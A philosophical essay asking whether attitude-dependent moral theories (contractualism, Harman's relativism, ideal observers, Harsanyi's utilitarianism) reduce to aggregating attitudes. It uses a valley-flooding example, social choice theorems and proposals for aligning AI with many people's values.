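Some researchers have proposed contractualism as a standard for AI systems that affect many people, and two of these proposals combine claims differently. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. Their ideal is mutual benefit, in preferences or welfare, though they mention Scanlon's test as another possible ideal. By the encyclopedia entry's classification, their definition is closer to contractarianism, the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier, in which self-interested people bargain for mutual advantage.

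They suggest measuring mutual benefit by the Nash product, which multiplies together everyone's gains over what they would have without cooperation. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 1 and 9, and another gives each of them 4. The first has the larger sum, 10 against 8, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 9. So this ideal does not add up gains, but it does combine everybody's utilities into a single number, and maximizing the product of gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Unlike Scanlon's comparison of 6 with 2, it does not need a common scale, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged.

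If the reservoir can't be built without an agreement, the fifth villager would refuse to agree to flood the valley, however many people it benefited. He would refuse even if he lost only 1 and everyone else gained 5, though his objection would then fail Scanlon's test.

Working out an ideal bargain takes a lot of resources, so Levine and colleagues would have an AI choose among simpler approximations, weighing each method's expected mutual benefit against the resources it uses. The AI might simulate a negotiation, imagine everyone following a rule, apply a rule people have already settled on, or maximize expected welfare using weights fixed in advance, perhaps equal ones. The last method is a weighted sum, so an AI built this way would sometimes add up people's welfare even though the ideal bargain is not a sum.

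The researchers tested part of the proposal by prompting four language models to judge 240 cases that AI agents might face. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it cannot contact. In half of the cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models prompted to follow rules did badly on these cases. Models prompted to simulate a bargain gave nearly perfect answers throughout but used the most computation, and models prompted to choose between the two methods fell in between. The researchers had set the correct answers by the same standard of mutual benefit that the bargaining prompt told the models to apply. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can apply the standard, not that the standard is right.

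In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, two of the co-authors, Gabriel and Franklin, also suggest a version of the framework that centers on impartial deliberation, which would bring it closer to philosophical contractualism.

Iason Gabriel's work concentrates on how people arrive at principles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticize the proposals that AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance to systems that affect many parties in many settings and neither has the right kind of justification. They argue that AI should instead follow principles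 that result from fair processes, because those principles can meet a standard of public justification.

In this proposal, principles get their authority from the fairness of the process by which people choose them, not from a sum of claims. The people involved might choose a principle that protects the fifth villager or one that adds up gains and losses. If they chose the second, the AI would have to follow it, but only because they had chosen it fairly.

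## The view that rightness is fixed by a group's agreement

Gilbert Harman holds that people's actual agreement determines what is right among them, even if they reached it on unequal terms, whereas Gabriel and Keeling require a fair process.

Harman set out this view in a 1975 article, which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015). A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas and small compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. In the same way, he argues, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply wrong.

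### Agreement in intentions

A group has an agreement in this sense when each member intends to follow some plan or set of principles, on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. Members can have such an agreement without saying anything. The players in an orchestra, for example, can usually tell when someone breaks theirs, though they might struggle to write it down. They agree for as long as they have these intentions, so there is no particular moment at which they consent.

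The thesis covers only what Harman calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that somebody ought not to do something, or that it would be wrong of him to do it. These judgments imply that the person has a reason to act differently. Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting only the "family" and has orders to kill a bank manager. Our moral considerations carry no weight with him. We can call him a criminal and say that such killings are terrible, but Harman thinks we misuse language if we say he ought not to kill the manager.

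Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that telling the gangster he ought not to kill is pointless but makes sense. Blaming a car for hitting a pedestrian would be senseless because a car cannot respond to reasons, whereas the gangster can. If we told him that he ought to get on with the killing, he would agree, and the denial of a sentence that makes sense should also make sense.

Lomasky seems right about how people talk, but Harman does not have to rest his case on usage. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978), he starts from a claim about reasons. A moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only because he is ignorant of the facts, has not thought something through, or has a defect such as irrationality. Legal demands, by contrast, can apply to someone who has no reason to obey them.

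This helps with the villager who sees nothing wrong with the reservoir. Opponents of the reduction claim had to find some fault in his judgment other than that four people disagree with him. Suppose he intends not to ruin his neighbors as long as they do not ruin him, but has not noticed that flooding the valley would break this understanding. He is then mistaken, and would be even if he persuaded the other four, because they have agreed in their intentions, not in their opinions about right and wrong. An AI that polled the villagers' opinions would get only evidence of what their agreement implies. If instead he has no such intention and would not form one however well he reasoned, he is outside the agreement, and it is not wrong of him to flood the valley. Neither conclusion depends on how many people are on each side.

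### Bargaining over harm and help

Most people think a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient and give the organs to five others who would otherwise die, although doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. We treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since the operation would kill one person and save five.

Harman explains why our morality has a stronger duty not to harm others than to help them as the result of a bargain between people of unequal means. Rich and poor, strong and weak would all benefit from a rule against harming one another. A rule that required everyone to give all the help they could would burden the rich and strong heavily and benefit them little, so they would accept only a weaker duty to help. In this implicit bargaining, people form intentions that depend on what others will do,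 and adjust them until they fit together. Harman says he is explaining this part of our morality, not approving of it.

Lomasky objects that self-interested rich people would refuse even a weak duty of charity, yet most of us think that the well-off have some duty to people in need. He also reports Christopher New's case of a strong, poor man with a weak, rich neighbor. The strong man gains little from a rule against harm, because he has nothing to fear and a lot to take. Harman could answer, as Hobbes did, that others can kill even the strongest person by stealth or by joining forces. He could add that the rich need the poor's cooperation in many ways and have to offer something in return. These answers are plausible, but they make the content of morality depend on who happens to be able to hurt or help whom.

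Lomasky prefers an explanation based on natural rights. Each person has a life of his own to lead, and harming him interferes with it, so there is a reason to forbid harm that is not equally a reason to require help. In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), Harman answers that relativism is the only plausible foundation for natural rights. If the rights hold regardless of what anybody intends, as Lomasky's appeal to Locke suggests, then rightness is not mind-dependent in this respect. Someone who already thinks rightness is mind-dependent therefore has more reason to accept Harman's explanation than Lomasky's.

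### How a bargain differs from a sum

Suppose that, unlike in the basic version of the valley case, the villagers can compensate one another, and that each unit of welfare one person gives up is a unit another gains. The fifth person will agree to the flood only if he ends up with at least 10, so each of the other four must give him at least 1.5. They will agree only if they also keep at least 10, so none of them will give more than 2.

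| | Each of the four | The fifth person | Total | Does everyone do at least as well as now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley | 10 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Flood, no payment | 12 | 4 | 52 | No |
| Flood, each pays 1.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 52 | Yes |
| Flood, each pays 1.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 52 | Yes |
| Flood, each pays 2 | 10 | 12 | 52 | Yes |

If they flood the valley, the total is 52 whatever the payment, so someone who cares only about the sum has no reason to prefer one payment to another, or any payment to none. But a bargain requires a payment, because the fifth person would refuse without one.

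A defender of the reduction claim can argue that whether a deal is possible still depends on the sum. In the variant where the fifth person ends up with 1 and flooding lowers the total, he would need 2.25 from each neighbor, more than any of them gains. When people can transfer welfare freely, they can all gain from a change exactly when it raises the total. Bargaining then settles only the terms of the change. But welfare often cannot be transferred freely, and then a higher total does not guarantee a deal.

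Requiring that nobody loses does not settle the terms. If each neighbor pays 1.5, the four neighbors keep the whole gain of 2 units, and if each pays 2, the fifth person gets all of it. The Nash product, which Levine and colleagues suggested as a measure of mutual benefit, is largest at 1.6, where each of the five gains 0.4. Harman does not offer a formula. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (Harman and Thomson 1995), he compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, where there is no correct answer in advance except in relation to some moral framework.

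The outcome also depends on what happens if the villagers fail to agree. The table's figures are based on the valley staying dry in that case. If the four neighbors can build the dam without the fifth person's consent, they can have 12 each and pay him nothing, because he has nothing to bargain with. If he can break the dam, he can bargain again.

Harman accepts that power shapes what a group agrees to. He observes that slaves, unlike animals, can organize and threaten to rebel, which can make it rational for slave owners to accept a wider understanding that includes them. Our concern for animals rests only on coherence, since it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals. Harman thinks this is why that concern is weak and wavering. If someone objects that forced agreements do not bind, he replies that this principle is itself part of our agreement, so people can criticize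 their morality from inside it.

### Which group

Even a group that bargained on equal terms would settle what is right only among its members, and it is often unclear who its members are. Harman says that a person typically accepts more than one morality, and that these can conflict. His example is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother although the king has forbidden it. Opposite judgments about what she ought to do can both be true, each relative to a morality she accepts. Similarly, one of our villagers might have one understanding with his neighbors that nobody floods anybody out, and another with a farmers' union that its members support every reservoir.

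Groups can also be smaller than they look. Harman believes that some professional criminals in America do not accept the demand not to kill, and that ignorance, bad reasoning and mental illness do not explain this. On his view, the demand then does not apply to them, even though it applies to people they live among. In the extreme case, a group has a single member, as with the pacifists Harman mentions who think it would be wrong for them to take part in killing but do not say the same of anyone else.

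James Dreier's relativism starts with one person. In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), he argues that accepting a moral judgment logically requires having a motivating reason, and that speaker relativism best explains this. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) describes a view of this kind on which "wrong" works rather like "I". Which property "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker's moral outlook, just as what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, so no agreement or bargain is necessary.

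On the simplest version of the view, two villagers who argue about whether the flood is wrong do not contradict each other, any more than two people who each report their own feelings. Dreier suggests that a conversation can sometimes supply common ground, as when people standing in different places argue about whether something is "here," but he thinks part of this problem remains. On Harman's stricter view, someone who calls an act wrong presupposes that her listeners and the person she is judging accept the same morality. If they do, they can disagree about what it requires, and if they discover that they do not, they have to stop talking as if they did.

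David Wong defends a more restrictive relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks that there is more than one true morality but that not every set of rules a group accepts is one. Moralities serve functions, such as making cooperation possible, and given human nature, only some sets of rules can serve them. Wong argues, for example, that any adequate morality will include some norm of reciprocity and cannot use falsehoods to justify subordinating some people to others. A slave society that relied on a myth about its slaves would fail the second condition even if the slaves believed the myth. These limits do not come from counting anyone's attitudes, but several moralities fall within them, so Wong needs something else, such as a group's history, to explain why one of them applies to a particular person.

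### An AI that serves many groups

Harman imagines intelligent beings from space who don't care about human life. We would resist them if they attacked us, he says, but it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack, since they have no reason to refrain. On this view, it would not be wrong of an AI to harm us if it did not intend to keep any human agreement and had no reason to form that intention. Designers who wanted it to act rightly would first have to make it intend to keep an agreement, and then decide whose.

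Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a closely related question about AIs that follow the combined ethical views of society, namely whose views should be included. He calls this the question of standing. Designers have to settle it before the AI starts to learn, because if the AI tried to find out who should be included, the answer would depend on whom it asked. Baum compares this to the extension of the vote to women, which happened in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

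Small design decisions can settle who has standing without anyone noticing. If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers' choices, people who breathe its exhaust have no say, and the car may go faster and pollute more than they would like. Baum also discusses people whom designers may overlook, such as children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. AIs might one day deserve standing too, but because they are easy to copy, they could outvote all humans.

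Harman's theory makes some of these cases harder. Infants and people not yet born cannot form intentions that depend on ours or threaten to stop cooperating, so they can benefit from an agreement only if the people who make it care about them or want their own principles to be coherent. Baum considers having living people act as proxies for those who cannot speak for themselves, but somebody would have to choose the proxies.

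Who has standing matters whether the designers prefer bargains or sums. Suppose that 30 people live downstream and the reservoir would leave each of them worse off by 0.1. If only the valley has standing, flooding raises the total by 2, and the villagers can share the gain so that everyone agrees. If the people downstream are included, their loss of 3 exceeds the villagers' gain of 2, so the total falls by 1 and no agreement to flood is possible.

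Someone who can influence who is included can therefore change the result without changing anybody's mind. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines ways of biasing an AI by manipulating the values it combines. According to the summary on the website of his institute, GCRI, these include altering the society itself, through fertility policy or genocide. An AI that followed Harman's theory could be manipulated in the same way, since changing a group's members can change what they agree on.

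The designers could give the AI a separate agreement for each group. It would then not need to combine the views of people who disagree, because each agreement covers only those who share the relevant intentions. But the valley and the people downstream may have different agreements, and the AI must still manage the one reservoir that affects them both.

The designers could instead treat all 35 people as one group. If every member must share an intention before it counts, the group may have agreed on very little, perhaps only that nobody should kill anybody. To get more guidance, the designers could say that a group has a rule when nine in ten of its members intend to follow it. That would count attitudes and overrule the minority, which Harman's definition of an agreement avoids. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work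 on aligning AI with human values often relies on aggregation across people without saying so.

Third, the groups could bargain with each other. This requires no threshold, but the designers would have to decide whether 5 villagers have as much say as 30 people downstream, and what the AI does if the talks fail. If the AI then leaves the valley dry, the villagers have to win the others over, and if it builds the reservoir, the people downstream have to pay to stop it.

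## Which ways of combining attitudes count as aggregation

If the villagers and the people downstream bargain over the reservoir, the outcome depends on what all 35 of them will accept. A defender of the reduction claim could call this a way of aggregating attitudes, and could say the same of every other theory covered so far. Whether that defense works depends on how broadly we define "aggregation".

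Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones, uses the word "aggregation" very broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as any function that assigns a collective decision to each possible combination of votes. If five villagers each vote for or against the flood, there are 32 possible combinations, and a rule can assign "flood," "leave dry" or "tie" to each. That makes 3³² possible rules, or nearly two quadrillion. One rule always follows the same villager's vote, another always picks the option that most villagers reject, and a third always picks "leave dry," however they vote.

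A moral realist who believes the flood is wrong regardless of people's attitudes would fill in the table the same way. If every such table counts as aggregation, realism reduces to aggregation too, and the reduction claim is true but uninformative. The claim is worth arguing about only if some theories of mind-dependent rightness could fail to meet the definition of aggregation.

### May's theorem

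May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that four conditions are enough to single out simple majority rule when there are two options.

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives an answer, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity.** If people swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
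- **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is winning or tied and somebody switches to it, that option wins.

Only majority rule meets all four conditions. May's own version, which Hansen (2009) sets out in symbols in *Kenneth O. May*, also allows people to be indifferent.

The proof is short for five villagers who all vote. Suppose three of them vote against the flood and "leave dry" does not win. By anonymity, it does not matter which three they are. By neutrality, the flood does not win when three vote for it either, so "leave dry" wins or ties. Now one of those three switches to "leave dry". By positive responsiveness, "leave dry" must win, but only three villagers are voting against the flood, which contradicts the supposition. So three votes always win, and adding a fourth or fifth does not change the result.

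Four of the five villagers judge that flooding the valley is wrong. If their moral judgments determine what is right by any rule that meets May's conditions, flooding is wrong, and the villager who sees nothing wrong with it is mistaken. But May's theorem holds for votes of any kind, including personal preferences. Four of the five villagers personally prefer flooding, so the same rule applied to their preferences selects flooding.

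The conditions are also open to dispute. A criminal court that requires a large majority to convict gives up neutrality on purpose, because it presumes the defendant is innocent. Someone who thinks morality contains a similar presumption against harming people has no reason to accept all four.

### A wider definition

Majority rule is too narrow as a definition of aggregation, because it leaves out Harsanyi's sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that voting maximizes total utility when each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose. With these weights, the four votes for the flood in the valley have a combined weight of 8, against 6 for the fifth villager's vote. If he would end up with 1 instead of 4, his vote has a weight of 9 and he wins. The vote is 4 to 1 in both cases, so a rule based only on the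 votes would give the same result in each.

Adding up utilities is a clear case of aggregation, so the definition should allow attitudes to have strengths. On this definition, a theory makes rightness an aggregate if its verdict depends only on which attitudes people have and how strong they are, and the rule that produces the verdict meets May's four conditions. A majority vote on moral judgments qualifies, and so does an equally weighted sum of utilities. The realist's table fails neutrality, and the rule that always follows one villager fails anonymity.

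This definition is narrower than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and someone proposes to give Paul a little of Peter's money. Paul is in favor and Peter is against. Now suppose Peter is the poor one and Paul wants the money for another Bugatti. Paul is still in favor and Peter is still against. If only the direction of people's preferences matters, the two transfers must be equally good.

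Considering how strong the attitudes are helps, since a hungry man probably wants food more than a rich man wants a second sports car. But Paul might be so devoted to cars that the two wishes are equally strong, and Peter might mind both transfers equally. A rule based only on attitudes and their strengths must then treat the transfers alike. Anyone who still sees a difference is judging the wishes by what they are for.

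### What each view gives up

Adam Smith's spectator judges wishes in this way. On the reading of Smith that protects the fifth villager, the spectator opposes the flood even though the other four want it. If everyone's interests were reversed, one villager would gain 6 from the flood and the other four would each lose 2. Neutrality requires the verdict to reverse too, in favor of flooding. But Smith's ban on hurting others for one's own benefit also applies here, so the spectator still opposes the flood.

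Firth's ideal observer also gives up neutrality. She does not react to the villagers' verdicts, so reversing all five would leave her reaction unchanged. Her column of the table looks like the realist's, except that an attitude determines its entries. That attitude belongs to a single imaginary person, so there is nothing to combine it with. But if "normal" means typical, Firth's theory becomes majority rule over idealized attitudes.

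Lewis changes the input as well, from what the villagers want to what they would desire to desire after fully imagining both futures. His theory gives a shared answer if all five respond alike, but no verdict that covers all of them if they split 4 to 1, so he gives up universal domain. Settling such splits by a vote would make the theory meet the definition. Michael Smith's theory is closer to Firth's, because it holds that everyone who reasons well reaches the same desire, however the villagers vote.

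Scanlon's test treats people alike and principles alike, but it isn't positively responsive if we compare only the strongest objection on each side. Suppose three swimmers are drowning at each of two rocks. The strongest objections are equal, so the result is a tie. If one swimmer crosses to the other rock, the numbers become 4 and 2, but the strongest objections are still equal, so the tie remains.

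Scanlon no longer accepts this result. By May's theorem, a lifeguard who always reaches an answer, favors no swimmer and no rock, and lets one swimmer's move break a tie follows majority rule, whatever reasons he gives. Scanlon's current view meets all four conditions when claims are equal, so in those cases it amounts to majority rule. It may still violate positive responsiveness when some claims are very small. If a viewer's wish to watch the match counts for nothing beside a technician's pain, that wish cannot break a tie between two technicians either.

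Harman's bargain requires everyone's consent. If the valley stays dry unless all five villagers agree, one vote against the flood defeats four votes for it, which violates neutrality. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes a rule that preserves neutrality by treating two options as tied unless everyone prefers the same one. But that rule treats votes of 3 to 2 and 4 to 1 as ties, so it violates positive responsiveness. Harman's bargain also violates anonymity, because its terms depend on who could build the dam alone and who could break it.

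| View | What goes in | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each person's moral judgment | None |
| Harsanyi's sum with equal weights | Utilities on a common scale | None |
| Adam Smith's spectator | Feelings that fit their causes | Neutrality |
| Firth's ideal observer | One imaginary judge's reaction | Neutrality |
| Lewis's theory of value | What each person would desire to desire | Universal domain |
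| Michael Smith's theory of rightness | What anyone would desire after reasoning well | Neutrality |
| Scanlon's test, strongest objections only | Personal reasons to object | Positive responsiveness |
| Scanlon's current view | Personal reasons to object | Positive responsiveness, perhaps, for very small claims |
| Harman's agreement | Intentions that depend on other people's | Neutrality, and anonymity when power is unequal |

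These theories give up neutrality more often than any other condition, and a defender of the reduction claim can ask what justifies this. If rightness depends only on attitudes, it is hard to see what could favor one option before we know anybody's attitudes. Harman can answer that what the villagers would be left with if they failed to agree affects what each of them is willing to intend. Adam Smith and Firth can answer that an attitude does favor one option, namely the disapproval an impartial judge would feel. This reply is coherent but shifts the dispute to where the judge's attitudes come from. If they come from what most people would feel, rightness may still depend on a count of attitudes.

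### Three or more options

May's theorem covers only two options. Suppose the villagers could also dam the next valley, where a rare bird nests and nobody lives. Each villager ranks the three options by how right they think each would be.

| Villagers | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who care most about their neighbor | Dam the next valley | Leave both dry | Flood this valley |
| Two who care most about the bird | Leave both dry | Flood this valley | Dam the next valley |
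| The one who sees nothing wrong with flooding | Flood this valley | Dam the next valley | Leave both dry |

Leaving both valleys dry still beats flooding this one by 4 to 1. But flooding this valley beats damming the next one by 3 to 2, and damming the next one beats leaving both dry by 3 to 2. Every option loses to some other option, although each villager's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) extends May's theorem to three or more options by adding a condition. The resulting rule chooses the option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one vote, but no option does so here.

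Other rules avoid cycles, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that they all have some other defect. With more than two options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can do all of these things: accept any rankings people might have, always produce a ranking without cycles, rank one option above another whenever everybody does, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid having a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The theorem also applies to moral rankings, so counting moral judgments instead of preferences does not get around it.

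One response is to let other options affect how a pair is ranked. The Borda count gives each option 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Leaving both valleys dry gets 11 points, damming the next valley 10 and flooding this one 9. Suppose the two bird lovers come to think that flooding out a neighbor is even worse than destroying the nests, so they move flooding this valley from second place to last. Nobody has changed their mind about whether leaving both valleys dry is better than damming the next one, yet damming the next valley now wins by 12 points to 11. This may be tolerable in an election, but it is stranger for it to change which of two acts is more right.

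Another response is to accept fewer kinds of rankings. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people cannot produce a cycle if the options lie along a line, such as possible heights for a dam, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. A filter might push people toward rankings of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites polls that recorded people's rankings before and after they discussed an issue, and the results are consistent with discussion having this effect. But informed and impartial villagers might still not weigh neighbors and birds along one line.

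A defender of sums can instead use more information than rankings contain. Arrow rejected this because "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as each person's utility is measured on a separate scale. If we double all the fifth villager's utilities, his loss of 6 becomes a loss of 12 and outweighs his neighbors' gains of 8, but his choices among gambles stay the same. We can settle which scale to use only by comparing his loss with their gains. Some rules that use such comparisons meet the rest of Arrow's conditions.

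These comparisons are not in the rankings, so a theory that sums has to get them from elsewhere. In Harsanyi's first theorem they come from the impartial observer's preferences between being one person and being another. One could avoid using an observer by setting everyone's favorite option at 1 and least favorite at 0. When there are only two options, this gives everyone the same stake, and the sum becomes a majority vote. With more options it has an odd result. In the encyclopedia entry's example, someone who is satisfied with a cheap diet counts as no better off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar.

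Scanlon also needs to compare losses between people, since he weighs one person's loss of 6 against another's loss of 2. The Nash product doesn't require such comparisons, but it ranks any two arrangements partly by how much people prefer each one to having no agreement, so a third option can affect how the pair is ranked.

### Maximizing and being described as maximizing

A theory's verdicts could match those of a sum without the sum being what makes acts right. Nolan cites Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, for the result that one can model a very wide range of moral requirements as instructions to maximize some quantity. A crude example gives every permitted act a score of 1 and every forbidden act a score of 0. Doing only what is permitted then maximizes the score, but the score merely records which acts are permitted. Nolan concludes that the result does not turn every moral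 theory into consequentialism with "arbitrarily alien-looking conceptions of value."

Nolan's soldier with the flag maximizes the expected satisfaction of his desires, but he has those desires because of the order. Nolan also describes a moral version, in which a woman gives $100 to charity because she believes it is her duty. Her desires explain why she gives the money, but not why she has the duty.

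A sum of several people's attitudes can also match a verdict without explaining it. Suppose we square each villager's loss before adding. Flooding the valley then gives a total of 36, and leaving it dry gives 4 for each of the other four villagers, or 16. Leaving it dry has the smaller total, which agrees with Scanlon's comparison of 6 with 2. With ten people on the other side, the squares add up to 40, so flooding has the smaller total and the two methods disagree. If we use cubes instead, the totals are 216 for flooding and 80 for leaving it dry, and the methods agree again. For any fixed number of people who would gain 2 each, some power is high enough to produce Scanlon's verdict. These sums meet every condition in our definition, but they do not explain the verdict, because we had to know it before we could choose the power.

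A defender of the reduction claim can answer that the count sometimes determines the result, as when votes make someone mayor. To support this answer, the defender has to give a reason for adding attitudes that does not depend on already knowing the right verdicts. Harsanyi's theorems are an attempt to provide one.

The explanation also matters to someone who cares only about verdicts, because a table of decisions for five people does not determine what to do for six, while a set of instructions often does. An AI that learned from cases with five villagers to add squared losses would agree with Scanlon's original test on all those cases, but it would flood the valley once ten people stood to gain.

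## Whether impartial choice must add utilities up

Whether Harsanyi's theorems give us a good reason to add utilities depends on their premises. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists the premises of the aggregation theorem as expected-utility theory for individuals and for society, unanimity, and impartiality. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers found several proofs that work, and the mathematics is not in dispute. Someone who cares about everybody equally but does not want to add utilities must therefore reject a premise or show that the utilities are the wrong thing to add.

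### Utility and welfare

The economist John Weymark formalized Sen's objection that utilities derived from gambles need not measure how well people's lives go. The valley case has so far used the welfare figures as utilities. If each villager's utility is instead the natural logarithm of welfare, the villagers are cautious about risk. They value a coin toss between a welfare of 4 and a welfare of 16, which averages 10, only as much as a guaranteed 8.

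| | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley | 50 | 5 × 2.303 = 11.51 |
| Flood the valley | 52 | 4 × 2.485 + 1.386 = 11.33 |

Harsanyi's observer adds the utilities and decides against flooding the valley, although flooding would raise total welfare. His verdict fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen concluded that the impartial observer theorem is about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense" and that the aggregation theorem is "primarily a representation theorem." On Sen's view, Harsanyi showed how to write a ranking as a sum, but not that it is a sum of welfare.

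Harsanyi never accepted this. He thought Sen was advising people to act exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to call the quantities they maximize welfare, which he described as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation." When pressed for some other measure of welfare, Sen appealed to introspection. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi was right not to see a problem. Everyone can agree that a villager is better off at 12 than at 10, and at 10 than at 4, but saying that a loss of 6 is three times a gain of 2 requires a way to compare the sizes of the steps. Greaves tentatively concludes that utilitarians before decision theory had not settled on one. If so, there was no fact about which of several scales their word "welfare" referred to. Harsanyi proposed a scale and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on it.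 Measured by the cautious villagers' gambles, the fifth person's loss is about five times as large as each neighbor's gain, and flooding does not raise the total.

Utility can also be measured without gambles. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) discusses a scale that Franz Alt derived by comparing the sizes of changes. If the conditions for adding utilities hold on both this scale and the one based on gambles, the two scales coincide, because at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. This helps Harsanyi only against someone who already accepts all those conditions. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but he does not think it vindicates Harsanyi.

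The objection doesn't refute the reduction claim, because an observer who adds the logarithms is still adding attitudes. Adding logarithms protects the fifth villager only up to a point. The observer narrowly refuses the flood if five neighbors would gain 2 each, but approves it if six would. Scanlon's original test would protect the fifth villager however many neighbors would gain.

### Fair lotteries

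Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked the premise that a social ranking must obey expected-utility theory. In a version of his case, a doctor has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Bob need equally, and giving it to either would be equally good. The doctor could hand it to Ann or toss a fair coin for it. Under expected-utility theory, a gamble among equally good results is as good as any one of them, so the coin toss is no better than handing the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. He accepted the axiom responsible, a form of independence, for a person choosing for herself, but thought that society may also care about how it reaches a result.

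The earlier argument held that all five villagers would prefer drawing lots for the loss to a dry valley, and that flooding the valley with a known loser is as good as drawing lots. Diamond's case blocks the second claim. Someone who agrees with him can approve of the lottery and still refuse to flood out the fifth person, who never had a chance to gain.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than people who choose for themselves. He also thought that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to policies that few people would accept. For example, if a coin toss is valuable in itself, the doctor may have a reason to toss one even when Ann would benefit slightly more than Bob. It is also unclear when she should stop, because if tossing a coin is better than handing Ann the dose, the doctor seems to have a reason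 to toss again after the coin lands in Ann's favor.

The natural answer is that Bob has now had his chance. But then "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the dose without one" are different results, and expected-utility theory does not require the doctor to rank them equally. If Bob minds being passed over without a toss, his utility is lower in that case, and Harsanyi can include the difference in the sum. He can also include any gain from conscripts serving more willingly after a fair draft lottery. But suppose neither Ann nor Bob cares how the doctor decides. Anyone who still thinks the toss makes the result better ranks one option above another when everyone affected is indifferent, which violates unanimity. Diamond's supporters can therefore keep the expected-utility axioms only by giving up another of Harsanyi's premises or by treating fairness as something people want.

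### Being someone and facing that person's risks

The impartial observer theorem faces a similar problem. Harsanyi's observer imagines not knowing which villager he will be, and also considers the risks that each villager faces. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) distinguish identity lotteries, which are imaginary accidents of birth, from outcome lotteries, which are risks that somebody actually runs. Harsanyi merges the two into a single set of odds.

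Grant and colleagues show that axioms like Harsanyi's lead to generalized utilitarianism if the observer distinguishes the chance of being a given person from the risks that person faces. The observer calculates each person's expected utility, applies a function to it, and then averages the results across people. For example, the function could be the natural logarithm, with the welfare figures again taken as utilities.

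- Leaving the valley dry scores 2.30.
- Flooding it with the fifth person as the known loser scores 2.27.
- Flooding it and drawing lots for the loss scores 2.34.

This observer rejects the flood if everyone knows who will lose but approves of it if the villagers draw lots, as Diamond's supporters would. In both cases the observer has a one in five chance of ending up at 4. The cases differ in whether that chance comes from possibly being the fifth villager or from a draw that all the villagers face.

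Because the functions may differ from person to person, the observer can also allow for some people disliking risk more than others. Grant and colleagues then add conditions. If the observer must be indifferent about which person faces similar risks, fewer functions are possible, but she can still care about fairness. If she must be indifferent between identity lotteries and outcome lotteries, she has to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk, and Harsanyi's sum follows.

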